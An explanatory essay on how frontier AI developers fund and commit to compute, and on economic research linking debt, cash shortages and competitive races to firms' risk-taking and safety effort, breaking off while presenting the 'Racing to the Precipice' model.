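# Spending discipline among frontier AI developers and its effect on the AI race

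## What frontier developers spend, and what counts as discipline

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five of the largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their biggest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. They must order compute a year or two before they know what those customers will pay, and they differ in how much they will order despite that uncertainty. A developer shows spending discipline when it limits its orders to what it could still pay for if revenue turned out to be low.

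A developer that must soon earn a great deal of money has a reason to build and release models faster than it otherwise would, and its rivals may then have a reason to hurry too. It is hard to establish how much these reasons affect what developers do, partly because their finances are hard to interpret.

### What the compute is for

Developers use compute for research (mostly running experiments), training (the long computation that produces a finished model), and inference (running the finished model to answer customers). The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and the combination of research and training. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that doubles its compute will therefore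 not necessarily release its next model sooner, because it may use all the new chips for inference.

Developers' computing capacity has grown very fast. OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, had data centres drawing about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since the plausible range for Google DeepMind alone runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

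Compute makes up most of the costs of every developer for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's costs totaled $9.7 billion in 2025. Compute made up 70% of that, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference, while salaries and everything else came to $2.9 billion. Anthropic has since reported that compute and infrastructure cost it 160% of its 2025 revenue, which is close to what these estimates imply. By the same method, compute made up 57% of costs at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

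### Ordering ahead

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and the cost of operating it at only $0.9 billion a year. Nearly all the money is therefore spent before the data centre serves any customers. The project also requires finding a site with a large power connection, obtaining permits, constructing the buildings and waiting for the chips. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Some of its contracts for power and buildings run for 20 years.

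Over such a lead time, a revenue forecast can turn out far too high or far too low. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. To correctly size an order in January 2025 for delivery 16 months later, Anthropic would have had to foresee more than fortyfold growth. A company that orders too little turns customers away and has fewer chips for research, while one that orders too much pays for idle machines.

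People often compare figures for this spending that belong to three different categories. Capital expenditure is money a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as buildings and chips. Operating costs are the costs of running the business in a given period, including rent on another company's chips. A compute commitment is a contract or announced plan to pay for computing capacity in future years, and most of it isn't counted in either of the other categories until the capacity arrives.

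In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, more than eighteen times as much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense alongside revenue of $16.286 billion. Global Data Center Hub reported that by 30 June the company had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments. Anthropic's categories overlap, so these figures can't safely be added together, which is one reason newspapers have printed such different totals.

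Commitments also vary in how binding they are. Under take-or-pay terms, the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% by value allowed no cancellation. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, by contrast, can be ended on 90 days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended*. A contract like this commits the developer to less future spending, but it also makes the capacity less secure, because the supplier can cancel too.

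### Where the money comes from

Google and Meta pay for compute with profits from their other businesses, mainly advertising. They own enormous numbers of chips and allot some to their AI laboratories. Their profits are large but no longer comfortably exceed their spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' expected capital expenditure at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how either laboratory would fare alone, because such conglomerates do not disclose the revenue and profit of their AI research units, as the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga observed in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

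OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. They rent almost all of their hardware and use investors' money to cover costs that their revenue from customers does not. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Partners supply much of the rest. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it.

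A promise to pay can itself raise money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how this worked for one batch of Anthropic's chips:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google-designed chips for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose secured $34.5 billion of debt from investors, to draw in stages as the equipment arrived. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.
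3. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who can claim the chips if the rent stops.
4. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the sale, promised to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

The largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The part without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%, though some of the difference is because its holders are also repaid last. A second set of loans, for the buildings, brought the total debt to nearly $50 billion. Anthropic had announced the programme in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. It could go ahead without having the money because lenders and suppliers believed it would have it later and took on part of the risk that it would not.

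SpaceXAI relies on the cash and credit of its parent group, whose main business is rockets and satellites. SpaceX builds data centres itself, so it bears the capital expenditure that Anthropic avoids. When its own AI unit does not need all its chips, SpaceX can rent the spare capacity to competitors, including Google and Anthropic. Forlini put the Anthropic deals, which are an expense for Anthropic but income for SpaceX, at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

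### Three ways to measure discipline

By the spring of 2026, commentators were freely using the word "discipline" to describe AI developers' spending. Axios wrote in April that Anthropic had "proved its spending discipline" while OpenAI spent aggressively. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had encouraged that contrast the previous December when he complained of "players who are YOLO-ing", slang for betting everything recklessly, as quoted in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Whether a company counts as disciplined depends a good deal on which ratio is used to judge its spending.

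The obvious measure of spending discipline is the ratio of purchase commitments to revenue. Anthropic's commitments, counting only fixed or minimum amounts, rose almost fivefold, from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Its run-rate revenue rose about as fast, from roughly $9 billion to $46 billion (four times its second-quarter revenue). The ratio was about six on both dates, so by this measure Anthropic's spending had become no bolder.

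That result is fragile. Dividing by Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion doubles the December ratio to twelve. When the obligations fall due matters even more. In November 2026 Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this fell due within twelve months. The total was about thirteen times the company's run-rate revenue at that point, and the part due within the year was about equal to it.

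Another approach compares the cash a company burns with the cash it holds, to estimate how long it can last without new money. By this measure, Anthropic looked very cautious. Tully calculated that in the first half of 2026 it took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent, after capital expenditure, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. (It also reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months, but nearly all of that was a paper charge, recorded because notes convertible into its shares had gone up in value.) The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the company had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion on hand. OpenAI's position was weaker. According to leaked accounts relayed by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion.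 The $122 billion it raised the following March would cover nearly six years of such losses, but OpenAI also planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, so the money would surely run out sooner.

Neither ratio answers the question that a cautious finance director would ask, which is how bad things could get before the company failed to pay its bills. For that one needs the lowest revenue at which it stays solvent. Over any chosen period,

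lowest survivable revenue = payments it cannot cancel + other costs it cannot cut in time − cash at the start.

Suppose a developer holds $100 billion, owes $60 billion a year under firm contracts and has $20 billion a year of other unavoidable costs. It could survive one year with no revenue. Over five years, its costs total $400 billion, so it needs $300 billion from customers, an average of $60 billion a year. How financially secure the company looks therefore depends on the period considered. New investment could cover the shortfall, but investors are least likely to offer it when revenue has been disappointing.

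This measure is the most informative and the hardest to calculate from outside, because it depends on cancellation terms and on how quickly customters might leave. Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, since about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had contracted to pay about $10.8 billion for future services, much less than the company's own obligations.

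So in mid-2026 Anthropic was careful with its cash but exposed through its contracts. Much of this contrast comes from renting rather than building. A developer that builds a one-gigawatt data centre with its own money spends up to $38 billion within a couple of years and has few commitments afterwards. A developer that signs a long lease on an identical building spends almost no cash at first but takes on huge commitments. Both may be making much the same gamble on future demand.

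### From money to safety

A developer may owe a lot, rush, or skimp on testing, and any two of these can be true without the third. But critics and defenders of these companies often argue straight from finances to safety, claiming that a developer that owes a lot will rush and therefore skimp on testing.

Spending more on compute speeds up work on the next model if the compute goes to research and training, but may do little for it if the compute goes to inference. The need for revenue can even slow research by moving chips from experiments to paying customers. How developers allocate compute therefore matters, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes it among the things the company thinks the public should be able to track.

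A model's release date depends on more than how fast it is developed. A developer can finish a model and hold it back, or sell an early version of a model that is progressing slowly. Financial pressure, meaning the need to raise money, earn revenue or reassure investors soon, could lead a developer to release a model earlier without speeding up its research. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and new models are one way to do that. A shortage of compute tends to delay releases, since a company cannot sell a model widely without enough chips to run it.

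Safety effort is the time, staff and compute that go into making a model less likely to cause harm. How a release date affects it depends on what the developer does with the time available. An earlier date leaves less time, but the developer might compensate by assigning more people or starting tests sooner. A later date helps only if the developer uses the extra months for safety work rather than for making the model more capable. Evidence that heavily committed developers release models sooner would therefore not show whether they test them less.

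Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not practise pacing (deliberately developing more slowly than it could, so that safety work can keep up) unless the rest of the industry did too. If developers watch one another that closely, one company's caution could ease the pressure on its rivals, or increase it by giving them a chance to pull ahead. The first question is which of these happens, and the second is whether financial pressure leads to faster releases. Nobody can rerun the industry with different finances to check, so evidence from formal models of races, and from experiments on them, also matters for both questions.

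## How debt and losses change the risks a firm takes: research before AI

Economists' theories differ on whether debt, losses and shortages of cash lead a company to take more risk or less. The evidence comes from airlines, factories and oil wells, but several of the explanations also apply to AI developers.

### Why indebted owners may prefer a gamble

Suppose a firm owes its lenders 60 and must choose how to launch a product. A careful launch brings in 70 for certain. A rushed launch brings in 100 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 60. The lenders collect first, and under limited liability the owners don't have to make up any shortfall.

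| | Careful launch | Rushed, goes well | Rushed, goes badly | Rushed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 70 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Lenders receive | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Owners receive | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The rushed launch is the worse project, but the owners prefer it because it doubles their average return, while the lenders lose 20 on average. If the firm owed nothing, its owners would launch carefully, because they would earn 70 on average instead of 60. With these numbers, the owners do better by rushing only when the firm owes more than 40.

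Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, named this the limited liability effect and analysed how it affects competition. In their model, two rival firms choose how much debt to take on, then how much to produce, and only then learn whether business conditions are good or bad. If R is a firm's operating profit and D its debt, the owners receive R − D when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The owners therefore choose the output that maximises the average of max(R − D, 0).

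More debt widens the range of bad conditions in which the owners get nothing whatever they do. Extra output normally loses money in those conditions, so owners who can disregard them want to produce more. Brander and Lewis compare the firm to a football team that is behind late in the game and takes chances it would usually avoid, since the worst it can do is lose.

If only one firm takes on more debt, it produces more and its rival responds by producing less. In the model, both firms take on some debt to gain this advantage, and they then produce more than would be best for their joint profits. The result matters for spending discipline because a firm that reduces its debt produces less, and its rival produces more. Brander and Lewis were writing about quantities sold, though, and an AI developer could sell more without taking more risk.

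Under the paper's reasoning, indebted owners would produce more output but do less of any activity that pays best when times are bad. The example given is advertising, which may do little in a booming market and a lot in a weak one. Much safety work seems to belong in this category, because it helps in cases where something would otherwise have gone wrong. If the owners would lose everything in those cases anyway, they would also do less safety work.

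Lenders may anticipate this. In the launch example, a lender who expects the owners to rush will lend only 40 in return for a promise of 60. The owners then bear the cost of their own rushing, and would gain if they could commit to launching carefully. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which restrict the borrower or let the lender step in when the borrower's finances deteriorate. Brander and Lewis deliberately left covenants out of their model.

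The predicted effect of debt depends on a model's assumptions. *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis, 1988) adds costs of going bankrupt. More debt still raises output if those costs are fixed, but if they are proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. Povel and Raith (2004) cite three models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, two in which it makes them less aggressive and one in which it can do either.

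### Rivals with deeper pockets

A firm that depends on outside money is also vulnerable to rivals that don't. Investors cannot watch everything managers do, so they may threaten to stop funding a firm if its results are poor. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) showed that this threat disciplines managers but also gives rivals a reason to hurt the firm's results. A rival with plenty of cash can cut its prices and accept losses until investors stop funding the firm. More patient investors would deter rivals from doing this, but they would have less control over the managers.

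Lerner (1995), in *Pricing and Financial Resources*, looked for this behaviour in the prices of 733 computer disk drives sold between 1980 and 1988. In the later years, when thinly funded firms with no other business could raise little money by selling shares, drives that competed closely with theirs had lower prices than others. This fits the theory, although we can't tell from low prices alone whether anyone meant to drive a rival out.

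OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Google and Meta, need investors to keep funding them. By Bolton and Scharfstein's reasoning, a large cash reserve protects such a developer because rivals would have to sustain losses for longer to drive it out. Spending discipline can therefore be a competitive strength as well as a form of restraint.

A developer without such a reserve may have a reason to gamble even if it has no debt. If the firm in the two-launch example owes nothing but its investors will close it unless it brings in at least 80, the careful launch guarantees closure, while the rushed one gives it an even chance of survival. Managers who want the firm to survive will rush. If the investors ask for only 65, the careful launch guarantees survival, and the same managers will choose it. The incentive to gamble therefore depends on whether the firm can reach the target without taking risks, and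 a rival can prevent that by cutting prices.

A wealthy firm can also put pressure on others by building early. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that existing firms can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle until a newcomer appears. Dixit (1979) analysed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* how decisions made before entry shape what a newcomer expects to happen afterwards. Robles (2000) studied in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* how growth in demand affects when idle capacity is useful in a two-period market.

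This argument fits data centres well, because nearly all of their cost comes before they open. Once the owner has spent that money, it does better to keep selling than to shut down, as long as the price covers the small operating cost. A newcomer has to expect prices high enough to recover the full cost before it will build.

For the same reason, a compute commitment should deter rivals only to the extent that the developer can't get out of it. A take-or-pay contract would deter them much more than a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. So the commitments that most discourage rivals are also the most dangerous to the developer that signs them.

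It's less clear that such commitments would calm a race among existing competitors such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, because Spence and Dixit studied whether a newcomer would stay out. If these companies have already built their own data centres, more capacity at Anthropic may lead to lower prices and fiercer competition. Early building also doesn't prove that a company wants to deter rivals, since growing companies ordinarily have reason to build ahead of demand.

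### Accidents at airlines and factories

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, measured safety, which these theories do not, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) with its accident rate the following year, controlling for factors such as flight length and foreign routes. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

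Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average to check whether good managers simply run airlines that are both profitable and safe. The link between profits and safety became stronger, but it was concentrated among small carriers. For large ones, Rose found no clear effect on accidents, and their reports of lesser hazards rose in more profitable years. Large airlines may have had easier access to cash, or federal safety inspectors may have watched them more closely. If inspection was the reason, the lack of a clear effect on accidents at large airlines is little reassurance about large companies in an industry without similar inspectors.

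A later study by Madsen, however, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. A company close to its target may be tempted to cut spending on safety because a small saving might be enough to reach it, while a company in deep trouble may not be.

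In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 American firms. When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so injuries were probably not causing the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still warned against treating this correlation as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

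They then looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave some of them a windfall.
- When credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, firms with a lot of debt falling due suddenly had to find cash.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses. This test was the weakest, as it covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms.

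Cohn and Wardlaw matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed. The three tests gave broadly similar results, which imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by about 8% to 12%. A hidden difference between the firms could explain all three results only if it produced the same pattern each time.

Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that these firms are short of money. Maintenance, training and supervision cost money now but prevent accidents later, so firms cut them to make loan payments. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal in 2016 that "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid." The cuts may well be a false economy, since the study also found that a one-standard-deviation higher injury rate went with a 6.1% lower firm value. The pattern seems to reflect managers lacking money for long-term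 spending more than owners taking risks at their lenders' expense.

Most of the other research that Cohn and Wardlaw review supports their finding. One study found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall products, and a recall is more like the release of a faulty AI model than a factory injury is. But Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw noted that this study used a small sample and counted violations found by inspectors, who can miss the kinds of neglect that injure people.

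These effects are modest, and it would be unwise to extrapolate from them to AI developers. A swing of 7.6 points in an airline's margin is tiny compared with the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025. Airlines and factories also know a good deal about what causes their accidents, and we can't use their records to estimate how much risk a developer adds by shortening the tests on a new AI model.

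### What lenders prevent, and what they don't

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) found that oil and gas firms invested more cautiously when they had more debt, which is not what one would expect if indebted owners liked to gamble. The study covered 184 firms, which have to report their spending on exploration separately from their spending on developing known fields. Exploration is much riskier, with 26.4% of exploratory wells failing, against 4.3% of development wells. In the most indebted quarter of observations, the share of spending that went to exploration was 21.6% lower than average. The firms also became more cautious after falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008 pushed up their debt relative to their value.

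Firms reduced risk most when they had borrowed from banks, had debts due soon or had strict covenants. Gilje concluded that monitoring by banks and the firms' desire to keep a good reputation with lenders outweighed the temptation to gamble. This agrees with a less cited part of Brander and Lewis's model, in which a firm run by its lenders produces less than one run by its owners.

But lenders who limit a firm's financial risks don't necessarily limit its risks to people. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after firms broke a covenant and their creditors gained more control, and it attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Lenders can monitor cash and earnings through quarterly accounts, but those accounts may not reveal a neglected machine until somebody gets hurt.

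The best evidence that indebted firms hurry comes from shale oil. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017), in *Drilling and Debt*, followed 3,557 wells through a period when waiting was worthwhile. In February 2015, oil for delivery in six months cost 11% more than oil for immediate delivery, and a firm could leave its oil in the ground at almost no cost. The most indebted fifth of firms nevertheless started production about a month earlier than the others, which cost them about 5% of a well's value, or $124,000 per well.

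Firms hurried most to complete wells just before they had to renegotiate their loans. Highly indebted firms completed 145% more wells in the month before a renegotiation than in the month after, compared with 63% more for firms with little debt. Completing a well cost $3.5 million and brought in at most $350,000 a month, so the firms weren't rushing to raise cash. The paper's explanation is that banks lend more against a producing well than against an unfinished one. The firms gave up some of the wells' value to have better collateral for their lenders.

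These findings fit together because different kinds of risk affect a firm's finances differently. Exploration uses cash and gives a lender nothing to rely on, so an indebted firm does less of it. Cutting back on safety saves cash, and finishing a project early puts the firm in a better position to borrow. An AI developer under similar pressure might therefore drop some speculative research, trim its testing and release a nearly finished model before its next round of fundraising. This could slow its research but speed up its releases. Only developers' actual releases can show whether they behave this way.

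### How an AI developer differs from an indebted firm

Brander and Lewis treat debt as a fixed sum that a firm owes regardless of its profits. A take-or-pay contract for compute works much like this. If revenue collapses, the developer's shareholders lose their investment, and suppliers may lose years of promised rent. A developer with no bank loans can therefore still have a reason to gamble at its suppliers' expense.

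Shareholders have little reason to rush when they have a lot to lose. In the launch example, the owners gain from rushing only if a careful launch would leave them with less than 30. Anthropic had a large cash reserve in mid-2026, so it still seemed to have something to lose. OpenAI had heavier losses and was somewhat closer to having nothing to lose.

Staying in business may also be worth much more than the profit on one launch. Suppose survival is worth an extra F to the owners and a failed rush closes the firm. The careful launch is then worth 10 + F to them and the rushed one 20 + F/2, so they prefer the careful launch when F is above 20. Investors in AI expect enormous future profits, so F should be large, and a reputation for reliability adds to it. This argument for caution fails if moving carefully would let a rival win and eliminate those future profits. Theories of patent races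 cover this case.

The other party to the contract also matters. Amazon and Google rent compute to Anthropic and own shares in it. In the launch example, a lender who also held half the shares would receive 65 from the careful launch and an average of 50 from the rushed one, so it would want the firm to take care. Chen and Duchin argue that collateral also weakens the temptation to gamble, because a lender who can seize valuable assets loses less if the gamble fails. Investors who can reclaim Anthropic's leased chips have some of this protection, as long as the chips keep their value.

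Long contracts probably restrain a developer less than bank loans do. The oil firms that became cautious had borrowed from banks and had debts due soon, whereas a 20-year lease may give a supplier few occasions to object. A long lease also removes some of the pressure to hurry, because the developer doesn't have to keep impressing its suppliers to get renewals. Funding rounds are the closest equivalent to an oil firm's loan renegotiation for a developer funded by shares and long leases.

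Unlike ordinary debt, contracts for compute also give a developer good reason to use the chips it rents for training or for customers, even if it is in no danger of going bankrupt. Once it owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips, using them costs little more. Spence and Dixit's reasoning about capacity applies here more directly than the theory of debt does.

Finally, the launch example includes only the gains and losses of owners and lenders. A badly tested AI model could harm people who have no contract with its developer, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Shareholders would not pay for the excess, so even a developer with no debts or fixed contracts could find it profitable to take too much risk.

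## Models of racing, from patents to AI, 1979 to 2023

A firm that develops a product slowly may lose the market to a faster rival. From the late 1970s, economists studied this problem with models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish takes the whole reward. AI researchers later built similar models in which a competitor can also get ahead by neglecting safety. These models help show when one developer's caution would ease the pressure on others, but few of them limit what a competitor can spend.

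### Why rivals together spend too much

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) models identical firms that each pay for research upfront. The more a firm spends, the sooner it is likely to make the discovery. Its chance of being first equals its share of the total research effort, so spending more lowers its rivals' chances, and it has no reason to take their loss into account.

In a simplified version of Loury's model, the prize is worth 100, research effort is proportional to spending, and nobody gains from an earlier discovery. Two competing firms will each spend 25. Each would still have an even chance of winning if both spent 12.5, but either could then gain by spending more. With four firms, each spends only 18.75, but total spending rises from 50 to 75. In the full model, extra rivals also make each firm spend less while the first discovery comes sooner, and too many firms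 enter.

This counts as overspending only if the prize reflects what the invention is worth to society. If the public would gain much more than the winner, a hurried race might be worth its cost. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition in research could push innovation beyond the best level for society. They also found that firms might research too fast while taking too little risk. Risk here means how uncertain the research is, not danger to the public.

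The timing of payment also matters. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compared Loury's model with one by Lee and Wilde, in which firms pay for research as they go and stop once somebody wins. In Lee and Wilde's model, extra rivals make each firm work faster. Vickers warned against treating this result as the opposite of Loury's, because Loury's concerns a single payment and Lee and Wilde's concerns a rate of spending. A firm that spends faster may spend less overall if the race is shorter.

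Vickers then combined both kinds of cost in one model, in which a firm pays for laboratories at the start and for researchers until the race ends. In a simplified version, when more rivals joined, spending on laboratories and researchers either both rose or both fell. AI developers' compute contracts also mix the two kinds of cost, so theory doesn't settle whether another well-funded competitor would make a particular developer spend more.

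### Why a laggard may give up

In Loury's model no firm can fall behind, because past research has no effect on what happens next. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let firms build up experience that made discovery more likely. They assumed that one firm researching alone could make a profit, but that two firms would both lose money if they both kept researching to the end.

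Under those conditions a tiny head start can be enough to win. The firm that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable regardless of what its rival does. The rival can foresee that it would have to quit then, so it quits now. This holds even if discovery is partly luck and the follower's chance is almost as good as the leader's.

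A follower has reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader, either by getting lucky at an intermediate stage of the research or by catching up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled the second possibility with firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a firm can spend 8 to complete one step or 20 to complete two. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

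When both firms are one step from the end, each pays 20, although 8 would be enough to finish. If one firm has one step left and the other has two, the follower can tie by hurrying, but only if the leader doesn't hurry too. The follower gives up 76% of the time, and the leader hurries 60% of the time in case the follower doesn't. If the follower has three steps left, it can't tie, so it quits, and the leader pays 8 and wins.

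Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Adding luck weakens this result. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them closes. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, both competitors slow down considerably once one gets ahead, but neither stops.

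The effect of one firm's caution therefore depends on its position. If a follower slows down, the gap widens and the leader can relax, but if the leader slows down, the gap closes and both have reason to hurry. A developer that cuts its compute orders could ease the race in a year when it is behind and intensify it in a year when it is ahead.

Quitting should be rarer in AI than in these races. A patent race has one prize, whereas several AI developers earn billions at the same time and release new models every few months, so a developer that loses one round still has customers and a chance in the next. Fudenberg and colleagues' strongest result also requires a market too small for two firms, which doesn't describe AI so far.

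### Money already spent

Giving up is harder for a competitor that has already paid. In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but would lose only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. B then faces the same choice. Each bid can look sensible at the time, but together the players can pay far more than a dollar.

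Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" in the dollar auction, according to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011). He recommended playing the game at a party when spirits are high, so these results are weak evidence about how companies plan their investments. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, showed that bidders who reason correctly would on average pay no more than a dollar in total, contrary to what Shubik supposed.

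A limited budget can prevent the escalation altogether. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what rational bidders should do when both have a fixed sum to spend. With $2.50 each and bids in multiples of five cents, one can reason backwards from the largest possible bid:

1. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the rival can't beat it.
2. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would need only 95 cents more to reach $2.50. Since the prize is a dollar, that bidder will pay it if challenged.
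3. A bidder who has already bid 60 cents would need only 95 cents more to reach $1.55, and so will also fight.
4. The first bidder therefore opens with 60 cents. The other would have to pay at least $1.55 to change the outcome, so it stays out.

Here the money already spent works as a threat because it brings the next large bid within reach, and the rival knows this. This adds to the reasons Spence and Dixit give for why a firm commitment to compute might discourage rivals.

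Unequal budgets can matter even more. In *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006), two bidders take turns and both pay what they bid. If they can raise their bids only by small steps, the bidder with the smaller budget drops out at the first opportunity, even if it values the prize more. The winner pays almost nothing because it never has to use its larger budget. If bidders can make large jumps, the prize usually goes to the one that can afford the higher bid and values the prize enough to make it.

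*Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Leininger, 1988) applied this reasoning to patent races. Research budgets helped determine who won and how much of the profit firms spent on racing, so Leininger concluded that firms' access to loans was important. Bolton and Scharfstein's argument about well-funded rivals supports the same conclusion.

These predictions assume that each side knows exactly how much the other can spend. AI developers' budgets are uncertain and can grow by tens of billions of dollars in a single funding round. If investors might always supply more, there is no largest possible bid to reason back from, and a developer may keep spending in the hope that its rival's investors will stop funding it first.

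### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of AI development in which teams compete by giving up safety instead of by spending money. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams receives a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
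3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels no longer matter.

A successful winner receives 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is small, the teams are close together and a little corner-cutting can decide the race.

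Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

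With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

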